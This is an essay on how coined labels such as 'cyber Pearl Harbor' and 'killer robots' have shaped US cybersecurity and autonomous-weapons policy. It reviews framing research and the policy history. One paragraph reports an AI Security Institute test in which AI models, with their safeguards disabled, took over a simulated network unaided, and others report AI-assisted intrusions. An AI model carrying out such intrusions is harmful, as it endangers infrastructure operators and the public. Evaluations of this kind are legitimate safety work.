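# How Buzzwords and Coined Framings Have Steered AI Security Policy

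## How a label can steer policy, and how to tell whether it did

People who want governments to act on computer security or artificial intelligence (AI) often give the problem a short, vivid label. Since the early 1990s security experts and officials have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", campaigners have sought a treaty against "killer robots", and legislators have written laws around "frontier AI". Psychologists and political scientists have studied labels for decades, mostly in other fields. They have fairly good evidence that wording can change what people tell researchers they want, but much less evidence that it changes what governments do.

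Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, with smugglers, dealers and users as the enemy. Longer and harsher sentences for drug crimes followed, and the US incarceration rate had more than quadrupled by 2011, when the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the episode in *Metaphors We Think With*. This sequence suggests that the label influenced policy, but it is weak evidence. Legislators may have voted for tough sentences because they had come to think of drugs as a war, or Reagan may have spoken of war because tough sentences were already popular. Most claims about the influence of labels on AI policy rest on similar evidence, in which a law or a budget line follows a phrase and someone infers that the phrase caused it.

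### Frames, agendas and threats

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some features stand out over others. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman listed four things a speaker can do with a frame: define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. The phrase "war on drugs" does all four by presenting drugs as an attack on the country, smugglers and dealers as both the cause and the enemy, and force as the remedy.

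What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Entman wrote, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions now with war likely later. Hardly anyone in the political elite argued for negotiation, so critics who favoured it got little coverage and put little pressure on officials. Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, Entman also argued that a frame gains power when people pack it into a term such as "affirmative action". Once everyone uses the term, a speaker who chooses another risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. This is probably the best reason to take labels seriously, since a label in a statute or an agency's name is very hard to avoid. But Entman cautioned that readers bring their own ideas to a text, so finding a frame in it does not show that the frame influenced anyone. Showing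 influence requires evidence of a framing effect, meaning a measured difference in opinion or choice caused by how the issue was presented.

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others do not. The political scientist John Kingdon described it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) as three streams. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions need action. In the policy stream, specialists work up solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey research on the model, describe the model as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Occasionally the streams meet in a "window of opportunity", when attention is high, a workable solution exists, and officials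 have a motive to choose it. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

The people who try to join the streams are "policy entrepreneurs". Drawing on earlier research, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from those who work out of sight, such as analysts and academics. Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017) includes framing a problem among the things they have to do well, and labels mainly help with this. With a good label, an entrepreneur can get a problem noticed, or attach a ready-made solution to a problem that officials have just noticed, but the label doesn't provide the solution or the votes.

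Securitisation is a narrower idea, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody succeeds in presenting it as a threat to survival, so that extraordinary measures seem justified. On this view, security is not an objective condition, and many attempts to securitise an issue fail. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that it explains how AI reached the security agenda but not what governments then did, which they say depended on the habits of their institutions. Not every label securitises an issue. "Frontier AI", for example, marks off a class of systems but leaves open how dangerous they are.

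### The same facts, or different ones

Researchers use "framing" for two largely unrelated practices. In equivalence framing, the speaker gives the same facts in different words. The standard example comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the certain option.

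The expected outcomes are identical, since a third of 600 is 200. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. If the reference point is 600 deaths, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better. If the reference point is no deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble to avoid them. (Their full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which people do not weigh at face value.) Other psychologists doubt that the two wordings carry the same information, since a listener may infer something from the choice of words.

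The framing effect itself has held up in large replications. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 well-known psychology findings, measured it at 0.62 standard deviations across 6,344 people. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found a larger effect among 88,181 people in 47 countries who answered the problem during the pandemic. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* describes the wider data from the same survey, in which 66 percent chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 37 percent when they read about deaths. But Rachev and colleagues found no relation between the framing effect and how closely people said they followed safety measures during the pandemic.

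In emphasis framing, the speaker picks which facts or values to put in front of people. Entman cites survey research on AIDS from around 1990, in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Labels for AI nearly always use emphasis framing. "Killer robot" and "autonomous weapon system" (a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action) can refer to the same machine, yet they bring different considerations to mind. It is harder to say when such labels mislead, because someone who changes their mind after thinking about civil liberties may have thought of something relevant, whereas someone who reverses a choice between identical options has made a mistake.

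### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

The best-known test of a single metaphor is Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 study. They gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others proposed social reform, such as better schools or a stronger economy. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics instead.

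In later online experiments, a single word, in "Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus", produced a similar gap, 71 percent of beast readers against 54 percent of virus readers. When participants instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, the two groups answered alike, so the word had an effect only when it described crime. In another version, people chose one of four issues to investigate, and 40 percent of beast readers picked policing or prisons, against 22 percent of virus readers. The gap vanished when the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people take in everything after it. If that carries over to politics, a label should matter most while an issue is new. The metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans'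 answers differed from everyone else's by about 8.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect of calling crime a beast or a virus. They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem", and another without the supporting phrases in the original text, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which suit a beast and a virus equally well. People ranked five policies after reading, and in the first two experiments they also ranked them beforehand. Each person scored from 0 (both top choices were reform) to 2 (both were enforcement). The metaphor made no detectable difference in any experiment. In the largest, the averages were 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". Reading about crime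 did move people towards enforcement. In the first experiment, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44, whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Both they and Steen's team had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement. But people rated such programs at 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted the option as reform and pooled the comparable part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one. As they expected, more beast readers than virus readers chose enforcement, 34.0 percent against 29.6 percent. They also objected that the word "problem" is not a neutral control, because it differs from the metaphors in vividness and apparent severity.

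The ratings independently support the recoding, but the effect is fragile because it depends on how one answer is classified. Under the old coding, the pooled data pointed the other way. Their other new experiment is better evidence, because it dropped the disputed option and offered only police patrols or school reform. Among 521 people, 61.0 percent of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, against 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. The metaphor therefore probably has an effect, but one closer to 4 to 8 points than to 18. In the same experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols. That gap is nearly three times the size of the metaphor's, which reverses the earlier comparison with party loyalty.

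### How large the effects are in politics

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing, which makes it broader evidence than two research teams' dispute over one paragraph about crime. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Its effects were also small in more realistic studies, in which people saw competing frames.

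Political labels normally compete with others, and AI labels attract rivals and critics too, so a poll that shows people one label on its own will tend to overstate the label's effect in a live debate. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration policy and found that voters fell back on their existing party loyalties, whichever side a frame favored. Daniel Hopkins came to a similar view of a real political label, "death panels", which opponents used against the US health care bill of 2009 and 2010. In the title of his 2018 article, he calls the influence of elite rhetoric "limited but real".

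These experiments mostly measure effects on citizens, so they don't rule out a large effect on policy. A label can also influence the few hundred people who draft bills and budgets without changing public opinion. If a statute regulates "frontier AI", somebody has to define the term, and the definition determines which companies must comply.

### Four questions

To credit a label with a policy, one needs answers to four questions.

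1. Who coined the label, and why? A campaigner with a treaty to promote and a journalist in need of a headline want different things from a phrase.
2. Where did officials take it up? Uptake means use in official texts, such as speeches, budgets, bills, laws, treaty drafts and the names of institutions. A line in a speech is cheap, while a definition in a law binds people.
3. What changed afterwards in money, law or public opinion?
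4. What would probably have happened had nobody used the label? This is the counterfactual, and the label's effect is the difference between it and what did happen.

A label's supporters and critics both tend to answer the first three questions and assume the answer to the fourth. Historians can observe what happened with the label, but they have to estimate what would have happened without it. Some kinds of evidence help with that estimate much more than others.

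A survey experiment comes closest to supplying a counterfactual. Because participants are randomly assigned a wording, the answers of those who read "virus" indicate what those who read "beast" would have thought had they read "virus" instead. Researchers have used such experiments to test the wording of questions about autonomous weapons and the effect of warnings about human extinction. But participants usually see a label once and answer within minutes, and no budget depends on their answers. A survey experiment can show that a label can shift opinion, but not whether it did so in a given year or whether any minister noticed.

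Researchers can track how a label spread by counting its use in texts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published from 2012 to 2019, for language that presents AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The raw number alone would overstate the frame's spread, because coverage of AI grew faster than use of the frame. CSET also sorted the uses by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share mentioned it to call for change or to criticise the frame itself. A simple word search would count that criticism as evidence of the frame's success.

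Counting uses of a label can also mislead, because one word can mean several things. Guo and Zhang mapped which terms occur near each other in AI policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, where the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, it was "stability". They conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but regulate different things. That is a strong claim to base on word proximity, and it depends on which documents were included. Still, the study shows why governments that adopt the same label may have different policies.

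Of the three methods, only policy histories can follow an actual decision. A historian can compare drafts, hearings and budget requests, and establish who wanted a measure before the label existed. But each history covers a single case, and its witnesses have reasons to exaggerate or disown their part in it. Comparison helps somewhat. If another country passed the same law without the label, or if funding was already rising at the same rate, the label probably had little effect. If a law copies something unique to the label, such as a boundary not used elsewhere, the case for an effect is much stronger.

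Dates are often the most useful part of a history, because labels often appear after the decisions they seem to explain. Kingdon's model accounts for this. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention moves between problems too quickly for anyone to design a solution from scratch, so solutions may need to be ready in advance. For example, an agency may want a new office for years. When an attack or a startling new product gets ministers' attention, the agency uses whatever phrase is current to describe the plan it already has. The phrase goes into the speech and the press release, and later readers find it next to the decision. In such a case, the label may still have persuaded some undecided people or slightly changed the design, but the policy came from the agency, and the event created the opportunity to adopt it.

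Most policy windows close unused, so many labels must have been coined and promoted without affecting policy. People rarely write histories of those. The labels that everyone remembers are disproportionately ones that happened to be in use when a government acted, so a collection of famous cases will make labels look more powerful than they are.

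## "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and US cybersecurity policy, 1991 to 2026

Japan's surprise attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, killed 2,402 people and brought the United States into the Second World War. A "cyber Pearl Harbor", also called an "electronic" or "digital" Pearl Harbor, would be a comparably shocking attack through computer networks. People nearly always use the phrase for an attack that has not happened yet, and they usually want Congress or the president to act before it does.

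### How officials took up the phrase

*Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) lists four people with some claim to the phrase: Winn Schwartau, a computer security expert and novelist; Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA; Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general; and John Hamre, a deputy defense secretary in the 1990s. Schwartau warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, the year he testified on computer security to a House subcommittee.

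Senior officials began using the phrase five years later. Perera (2012), in *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, searched the Nexis news archive and found no use of it before June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch warned of hackers launching such an attack. The archive evidently misses the earliest uses, but it is a fair guide to when officials adopted the phrase. Within three weeks, Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick told a Senate subcommittee that the country would suffer a cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor "at some point".

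President Clinton set up a commission under Marsh that same July to study threats to eight kinds of infrastructure, including electricity, banking and water. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* connects the commission with Senator Sam Nunn's concerns about an "electronic Pearl Harbor". But the phrase probably did not produce the commission. Clinton signed the order the day before Gorelick testified, and the order followed a review she had led after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

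By 1998 Senator Jon Kyl was complaining that Pearl Harbor was too mild a comparison. Perera found that use of the phrase rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and stayed high, although experts kept trying to get rid of it. James Lewis, a former Clinton administration official, told a conference in 2003 that he had first seen the phrase in 1995. Since then there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks and no comparable headlines about cyberterrorism, according to Government Executive's *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'* (2003). Two years later Congressman Sherwood Boehlert warned of the cyber equivalent of Hurricane Katrina, and Route Fifty's *'Did you hear...'* (2005) said the older phrase could now be retired. Lewis's circle of security experts later offered a free pizza dinner to anyone who could think of a better term,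 but none of the entries, which included "Digital Dunkirk", caught on.

### Lawson and Middleton's study

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), by Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, uses rhetorical and content analysis to trace the phrase from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Lawson and Middleton found that its meaning stayed largely the same throughout that period. It referred to a catastrophic attack with physical effects on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. They also found that government officials did most to spread the idea, and that the news media repeated officials' claims uncritically, even though the claims were often vague about who would attack and often lacked evidence.

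The phrase's meaning has varied somewhat. Straub points out that other writers have used it for complacency, undefended systems, or a loss of money and data without physical damage. Officials have stretched it too. In 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, the director of the National Security Agency, applied it to North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures, which was meant to stop the release of a film. Straub proposes splitting the comparison into the attacker's goal, the event itself and its effect on the public. The split is useful because an incident can match one of these without the others. For example, the theft of a studio's files may alert people to a danger without doing anything like the damage of 1941.

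The finding about the press also needs qualifying, because several journalists, including Perera, attacked the phrase. But Perera wrote for a trade publication whose readers already knew the subject, while Leon Panetta's October 2012 warning appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*.

### Panetta's speech, the failed bill and the money

Panetta, then the defense secretary, told a group of business executives that a cyber Pearl Harbor would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and would "paralyze and shock the nation". He had used the comparison before, in testimony as CIA director and at a Senate hearing that June. Recent cyberattacks gave the comparison more force. Physics Today's *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012), summarising the *Times* report, mentions a wave of attacks on large American banks and an attack on the Saudi state oil company.

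Panetta also had a bill to promote. Arquilla (2012), in *Panetta's Wrong About a Cyber 'Pearl Harbor'*, thought the Obama administration had revived the image because it considered the phrase essential to passing legislation. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 would have set security standards for companies that run critical infrastructure, and its sponsors had already made the standards voluntary to win over Republicans and business groups. On August 2, 52 senators voted to end debate on the bill, eight short of the 60 needed. Panetta gave his speech on October 11 and urged Congress to pass the bill. The Senate voted again on November 14, and 51 senators were in favour.

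"Cyber Pearl Harbor" had no detectable effect on senators' votes, and few labels get as clear a before-and-after test. The test is imperfect because a general election fell between the two votes and most senators had already taken a position. The second limitation is common, though, since people who use a label to pass a law usually face opponents who have made up their minds.

The administration then acted without Congress. On February 12, 2013, Obama signed an executive order directing the government's standards agency to develop a voluntary security framework with industry. In his State of the Union address that evening, he warned that enemies were seeking the ability to sabotage the power grid. Richelson's *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security* presents the address alongside Panetta's speech. Panetta's warning may have made the order easier to defend, but the lost vote probably influenced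 it more. The White House had already said in August 2012, days after the bill's first defeat, that it was considering an executive order.

The phrase's effect on spending is harder to trace. US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks, had about a thousand people when *Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014) described its interest in growing nearly five-fold. The plan became public in January 2013, less than four months after Panetta's speech, and Congress more than doubled the command's budget for 2014, to roughly $450 million. But the Pentagon had created the command in 2009, after finding malicious code on its classified networks, and it almost certainly began planning such an expansion before Panetta spoke in October 2012. Spending on defending government networks had started to climb even earlier. In January 2008 President George W. Bush approved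 a large, mostly secret programme after his intelligence chief persuaded him that the danger was immediate. Accounts of its five-year cost range from $18 billion to $50 billion.

Other countries made similar choices at about the same time. Britain announced a £650 million cybersecurity programme in 2010, and Israel's government resolved in 2011 to build up its national cybersecurity capacity. Pearl Harbor has far less emotional force in either country. This suggests that much of the American growth would have happened without the phrase, though the size of that share can't be determined from these cases.

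Aaron Reid's University of Georgia dissertation makes the best case that fear helped drive US spending on cyber operations. Reid compares the cyber operations budget with that of the nuclear triad (the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons) and judges them to be similar in size. Nuclear budgets grew after the world had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody has seen a cyberattack of comparable force. Vivid descriptions of an imaginary attack may have partly substituted for a real one in building support for the spending. But Reid also finds that many in the elite hoped cyber weapons would shorten wars and spare lives, which would give a government a reason to spend on them whether or not it expected an attack.

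In 1998 the government set up a centre under the FBI to deal with both terrorists and hackers. According to an article published by the Center for Inquiry (2006), fear of an electronic Pearl Harbor led the centre to spend every increase that Congress had earmarked for counter-terrorism on agents who investigated hackers. If so, the phrase helped divert counter-terrorism money shortly before September 11, 2001. However, the claim rests on a single source from 2002, and putting both jobs in one budget made the diversion possible whatever anyone called the threat.

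Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 amid similar warnings. That August, Senator Susan Collins, a sponsor of the failed 2012 bill, urged her colleagues to adopt it to make a "cyber 9/11" less likely. The law encouraged companies to share information about threats and protected them from lawsuits when they did, which businesses had wanted all along, but it left out security standards for infrastructure. The warnings had hardly changed since 2012, so the bill's contents are the more likely reason it passed.

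### Funding term or fair comparison

John Robb, a former special operations pilot who writes about warfare, called the phrase "just a funding term" in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012). George Smith had made a similar accusation in 1998, arguing in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* that most of the experts who vouched for the danger either drew a government salary or sold security services. Both men may be right about the motives, and Lawson and Middleton's evidence that officials led the way fits with this. But an agency that wants money can also be right about a threat, so motive doesn't settle whether the comparison is a good one.

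Arquilla, who teaches defence analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected to the comparison. In 1941 a large part of the Pacific Fleet lay at anchor in one harbour, and its "Battleship Row" was a single point of failure. Cyberspace has no such point, he wrote, because the designers of the early internet wanted communications to survive even a nuclear war. He still warned that attacks on the privately owned networks the armed forces depend on could virtually cripple those forces in the field.

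James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence and surprise attack, bases his defence of the phrase on that military danger. Straub quotes his definition, in which a weaker opponent combines a cyberattack with conventional operations to present the United States with "a fait accompli". The attack would be cheap and would disable expensive forces. Wirtz's chapter opens the collection that Arquilla edited with Emily Goldman, an adviser at Cyber Command, only 15 months after Arquilla's own article against the phrase. In their introduction, Goldman and Arquilla stress that the 1941 attack came when relations with Japan were at their worst and after Washington had sent warnings. Commanders' response to those warnings left the fleet more exposed to an attack from the air. Goldman and Arquilla conclude that, besides improving its technology, the United States has to persuade enemies that its forces would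 keep working after a strike, so that a strike looks pointless.

This is a serious argument, though Cyber Command, which sponsored the collection, had an obvious interest in it. Wirtz also describes an attack on military forces in the opening hours of a war, whereas Panetta spoke about power grids and water supplies. Wirtz's reasoning gives good grounds for protecting military logistics and communications, but setting standards for electricity companies would need further justification. Because both men use the same phrase, a listener can easily take support for one claim as support for the other.

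The history of Pearl Harbor also makes it unclear why an enemy would want to attempt a cyber version. Straub cites the political scientist John Mueller, who calls the losses of 1941 a "military inconvenience" that American factories soon replaced. Japan hoped to break the American will to fight but instead united the country for war. Lewis told The Christian Science Monitor that a state that took down the US power grid might repeat Japan's blunder by galvanising Americans. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, replied in the same article that one should judge adversaries by what they can do rather than by what they intend. The disagreement is about whether deterrence works, which a study of the phrase cannot settle.

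### What frightening scenarios do to an audience

Lawson has argued for years that such scenarios are unrealistic and encourage bad policy, for instance in the Mercatus Center's *Beyond Cyber-Doom*. He and three colleagues also tried to observe how the scenarios affect an audience. Research on fear appeals, mostly in health communication, suggests that a frightening message works when people believe that the threat is serious, that it could affect them, that a remedy exists, and that they can carry it out. Fear without a remedy tends to make people avoid the subject.

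In October 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a drama about a cyberattack that causes a ten-day national blackout. Lawson's team collected 16,501 tweets with the programme's hashtag from that night and the following hours, and two people coded a random tenth of them. Of the coded tweets, about 36 percent expressed a sense of being at risk, and 26 percent described the threat as severe. Only a fifth mentioned any response. About 99 percent gave no sign that the writer felt able to do anything, and none mentioned a step that ordinary people could take to prevent such an attack. About 16 percent were fatalistic or showed a wish to avoid the subject. The team concluded that extreme scenarios without a clear remedy are counterproductive.

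That is more than the data can support. The study had no comparison group and did not measure what the same people thought beforehand, and 70 percent of the tweets passed on someone else's words. More than four-fifths of the tweets showed no fatalism. The study also measured reactions to a television drama about helpless families, whereas Panetta presented his audience with a bill as a remedy.

Controlled experiments have mostly tested reactions to news of cyberattacks rather than to the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor." *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023) pooled 18 studies in which 6,020 people saw simulated attacks, and found high levels of psychological harm. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which vivid news reports of attacks on railways led people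 to demand military retaliation, even when the authorities were unsure who was responsible. In another, people who saw frightening attacks by terrorist groups became willing to give up a broad range of civil liberties. One-off experiments like these probably overstate how strongly the public would react over months, but they suggest that an attack need not destroy anything to change what people want from their government.

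Shandler and colleagues argue that governments overlook what an attack does to people when they judge it by its physical destruction. If this is right, officials who wait for a "cyber Pearl Harbor" may underrate smaller attacks that frighten people and damage their trust in government.

For *Fear over facts* (2024), Dor, Shandler and colleagues were already running a survey in Israel when hackers attacked a hospital there, so they could question the same people before and after. Those who already found cyberattacks threatening felt considerably more threatened afterwards, while those who had thought them harmless became more certain of that. Few people seem to have treated the attack as new evidence. Decades of warnings may have helped form the beliefs people bring to such an event, but the survey was not designed to find out where those beliefs came from.

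### The charge of distortion: 2016 and SolarWinds

In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and had them published, while a Russian company spread divisive messages on social media. Neither operation caused a blackout. Lawson and Middleton argued in C4ISRNET that constant worry about doomsday had made it harder for Americans to see the threats they really faced. They quoted Lewis, who said that a defence focused on infrastructure had become "a cyber Maginot Line" that opponents went around.

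The prediction was wrong about what Russia would do, and officials had reason to doubt it at the time. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2015 that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. It's less clear that the image caused the failure. The FBI warned the Democratic National Committee of an intrusion in September 2015, but committee staff did not take the warning seriously. The White House hesitated to speak out in 2016 partly because it feared seeming to take sides in an election. Neither problem had much to do with power grids. Protecting infrastructure was also reasonable, since Russian hackers caused brief blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later.

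In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into US government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and parts of the Pentagon, through SolarWinds software. Some commentators said the cyber Pearl Harbor had arrived, and Senator Richard Durbin called the breach "virtually a declaration of war". *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (Lawson and Valeriano 2020) replied that the hackers had been spying, as rival states regularly do. A week earlier Sidney Powell, who had worked on President Trump's legal team, had used the same phrase for an attack on voting machines that never took place.

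Lawson and Valeriano also said the government missed the intrusion because the possibility of a major hack during the 2020 election had distracted it. This does little to support the case against the phrase. If officials were watching the election, they had learned the lesson of 2016, and that lesson led them to look in the wrong place. Whichever attack is most recent, or seems most vivid, will draw attention away from others. "Cyber Pearl Harbor" probably added to the distraction, but the cyber provisions in that year's defence bill, which Lawson and Valeriano called the most significant to date, dealt largely with hunting for intruders and coordinating agencies. Congress had settled on those provisions before the news broke, and they would have been useful against spies.

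The clearer harm is to public debate after an incident. A phrase that predicts catastrophe encourages people to call each large breach an act of war, and it makes inventions like Powell's easier. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) made a similar complaint in Britain after the minister Pat McFadden gave a dire account of Russia's cyber capabilities. It argued that such talk helps Russia, because Russian information operations aim to make Western countries look vulnerable.

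### Whether the image fits better in 2026

Sceptics have long argued that a devastating attack would take more skill, people and preparation than most enemies have. AI has weakened that argument. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports a test of two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The models took over the simulated company's systems without human help in every run they completed. The testers had not planted any weaknesses, and an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The median cost for the newer of the two models was $168. Wirtz's weak opponent with a cheap weapon was theoretical in 2014, but the low price, at least, now looks realistic.

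The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company or ministry may have people who notice an intruder and shut it out, but many organisations have no such people and weaker systems than the one in the test.

Many attacks have been reported outside the laboratory. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked increase from September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were using AI to work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but defenders already knew their methods, and the centre thought good ordinary security would stop nearly all of the attacks. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over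 AI cyberattacks* (December 2026), the FBI warned early that month that AI-enabled campaigns had been aimed since at least October at critical infrastructure around the world, the same kind of target Panetta named in 2012.

The phrase has become more accurate about what attackers can do and where they aim, but it is still a poor guide to how attacks arrive and what would stop them. Pearl Harbor was a single attack by one state on one morning, and the armed forces answered it. The British centre describes many intruders at once, and its remedy is for thousands of organisations to keep up routine security work that most already know they should do. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser who had warned of a digital Pearl Harbor since 2000, came closer to this pattern when he spoke of "daily digital Pearl Harbors". A state that used AI to disable American military networks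 at the start of a war would fit the original comparison much better, and the institute's results make that easier to imagine than it was when Panetta spoke.

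## "Killer robots" and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

"Killer robots" is the campaigners' name for autonomous weapon systems. Activists promoted it because they wanted a ban, whereas "cyber Pearl Harbor" spread mainly through officials who wanted laws and money. Researchers have tested the name "killer robots" in surveys. The campaign has kept autonomous weapons on governments' agendas since 2013, but as of December 2026 there is no treaty.

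### Who chose the name

Before the campaign existed, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used "Killer Robots" as the title of a 2007 article about who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. In 2009 Sparrow, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group that wanted governments to discuss limits on such weapons. Large human rights organisations mostly stayed away from the issue. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies advocacy networks, argues in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that a new cause rarely gets far until one of a few leading organisations adopts it, as Human Rights Watch did with autonomous weapons in 2012.

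In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots". The text mostly used the term "fully autonomous weapons". It sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a person's command, one with a human "on the loop" can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it, and one with a human "out of the loop" needs no human involvement. *Losing Humanity* counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human was out of the loop, or if supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference. The report said that no such weapons existed yet but that some could within 20 to 30 years, and it called on governments to ban their development, production and use by treaty.

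Human Rights Watch had helped lead the campaign behind the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, so its staff knew how to build a coalition. With other groups it formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched in London in April 2013 with a mock robot in front of Parliament. The name closely fits Entman's account of a frame because it identifies the culprit, condemns what it does and, with "stop", gives the remedy. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of injured people, but killer robots did not yet exist and had no victims to show. The name helped solve this problem by evoking robots that nearly everyone had seen in films.

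The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, too soon for the report to have prompted it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### How the issue reached the UN

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to declare moratoria on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". That November, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject. The convention is a framework to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon.

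The convention had one encouraging precedent. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But the parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of the 128 can block a decision.

In 2013 the convention's parties told its chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which governments set up a formal expert group. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the group worked under two-year mandates from 2017. It agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. At the five-yearly review conference in December 2021, the parties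 failed to agree to start treaty negotiations.

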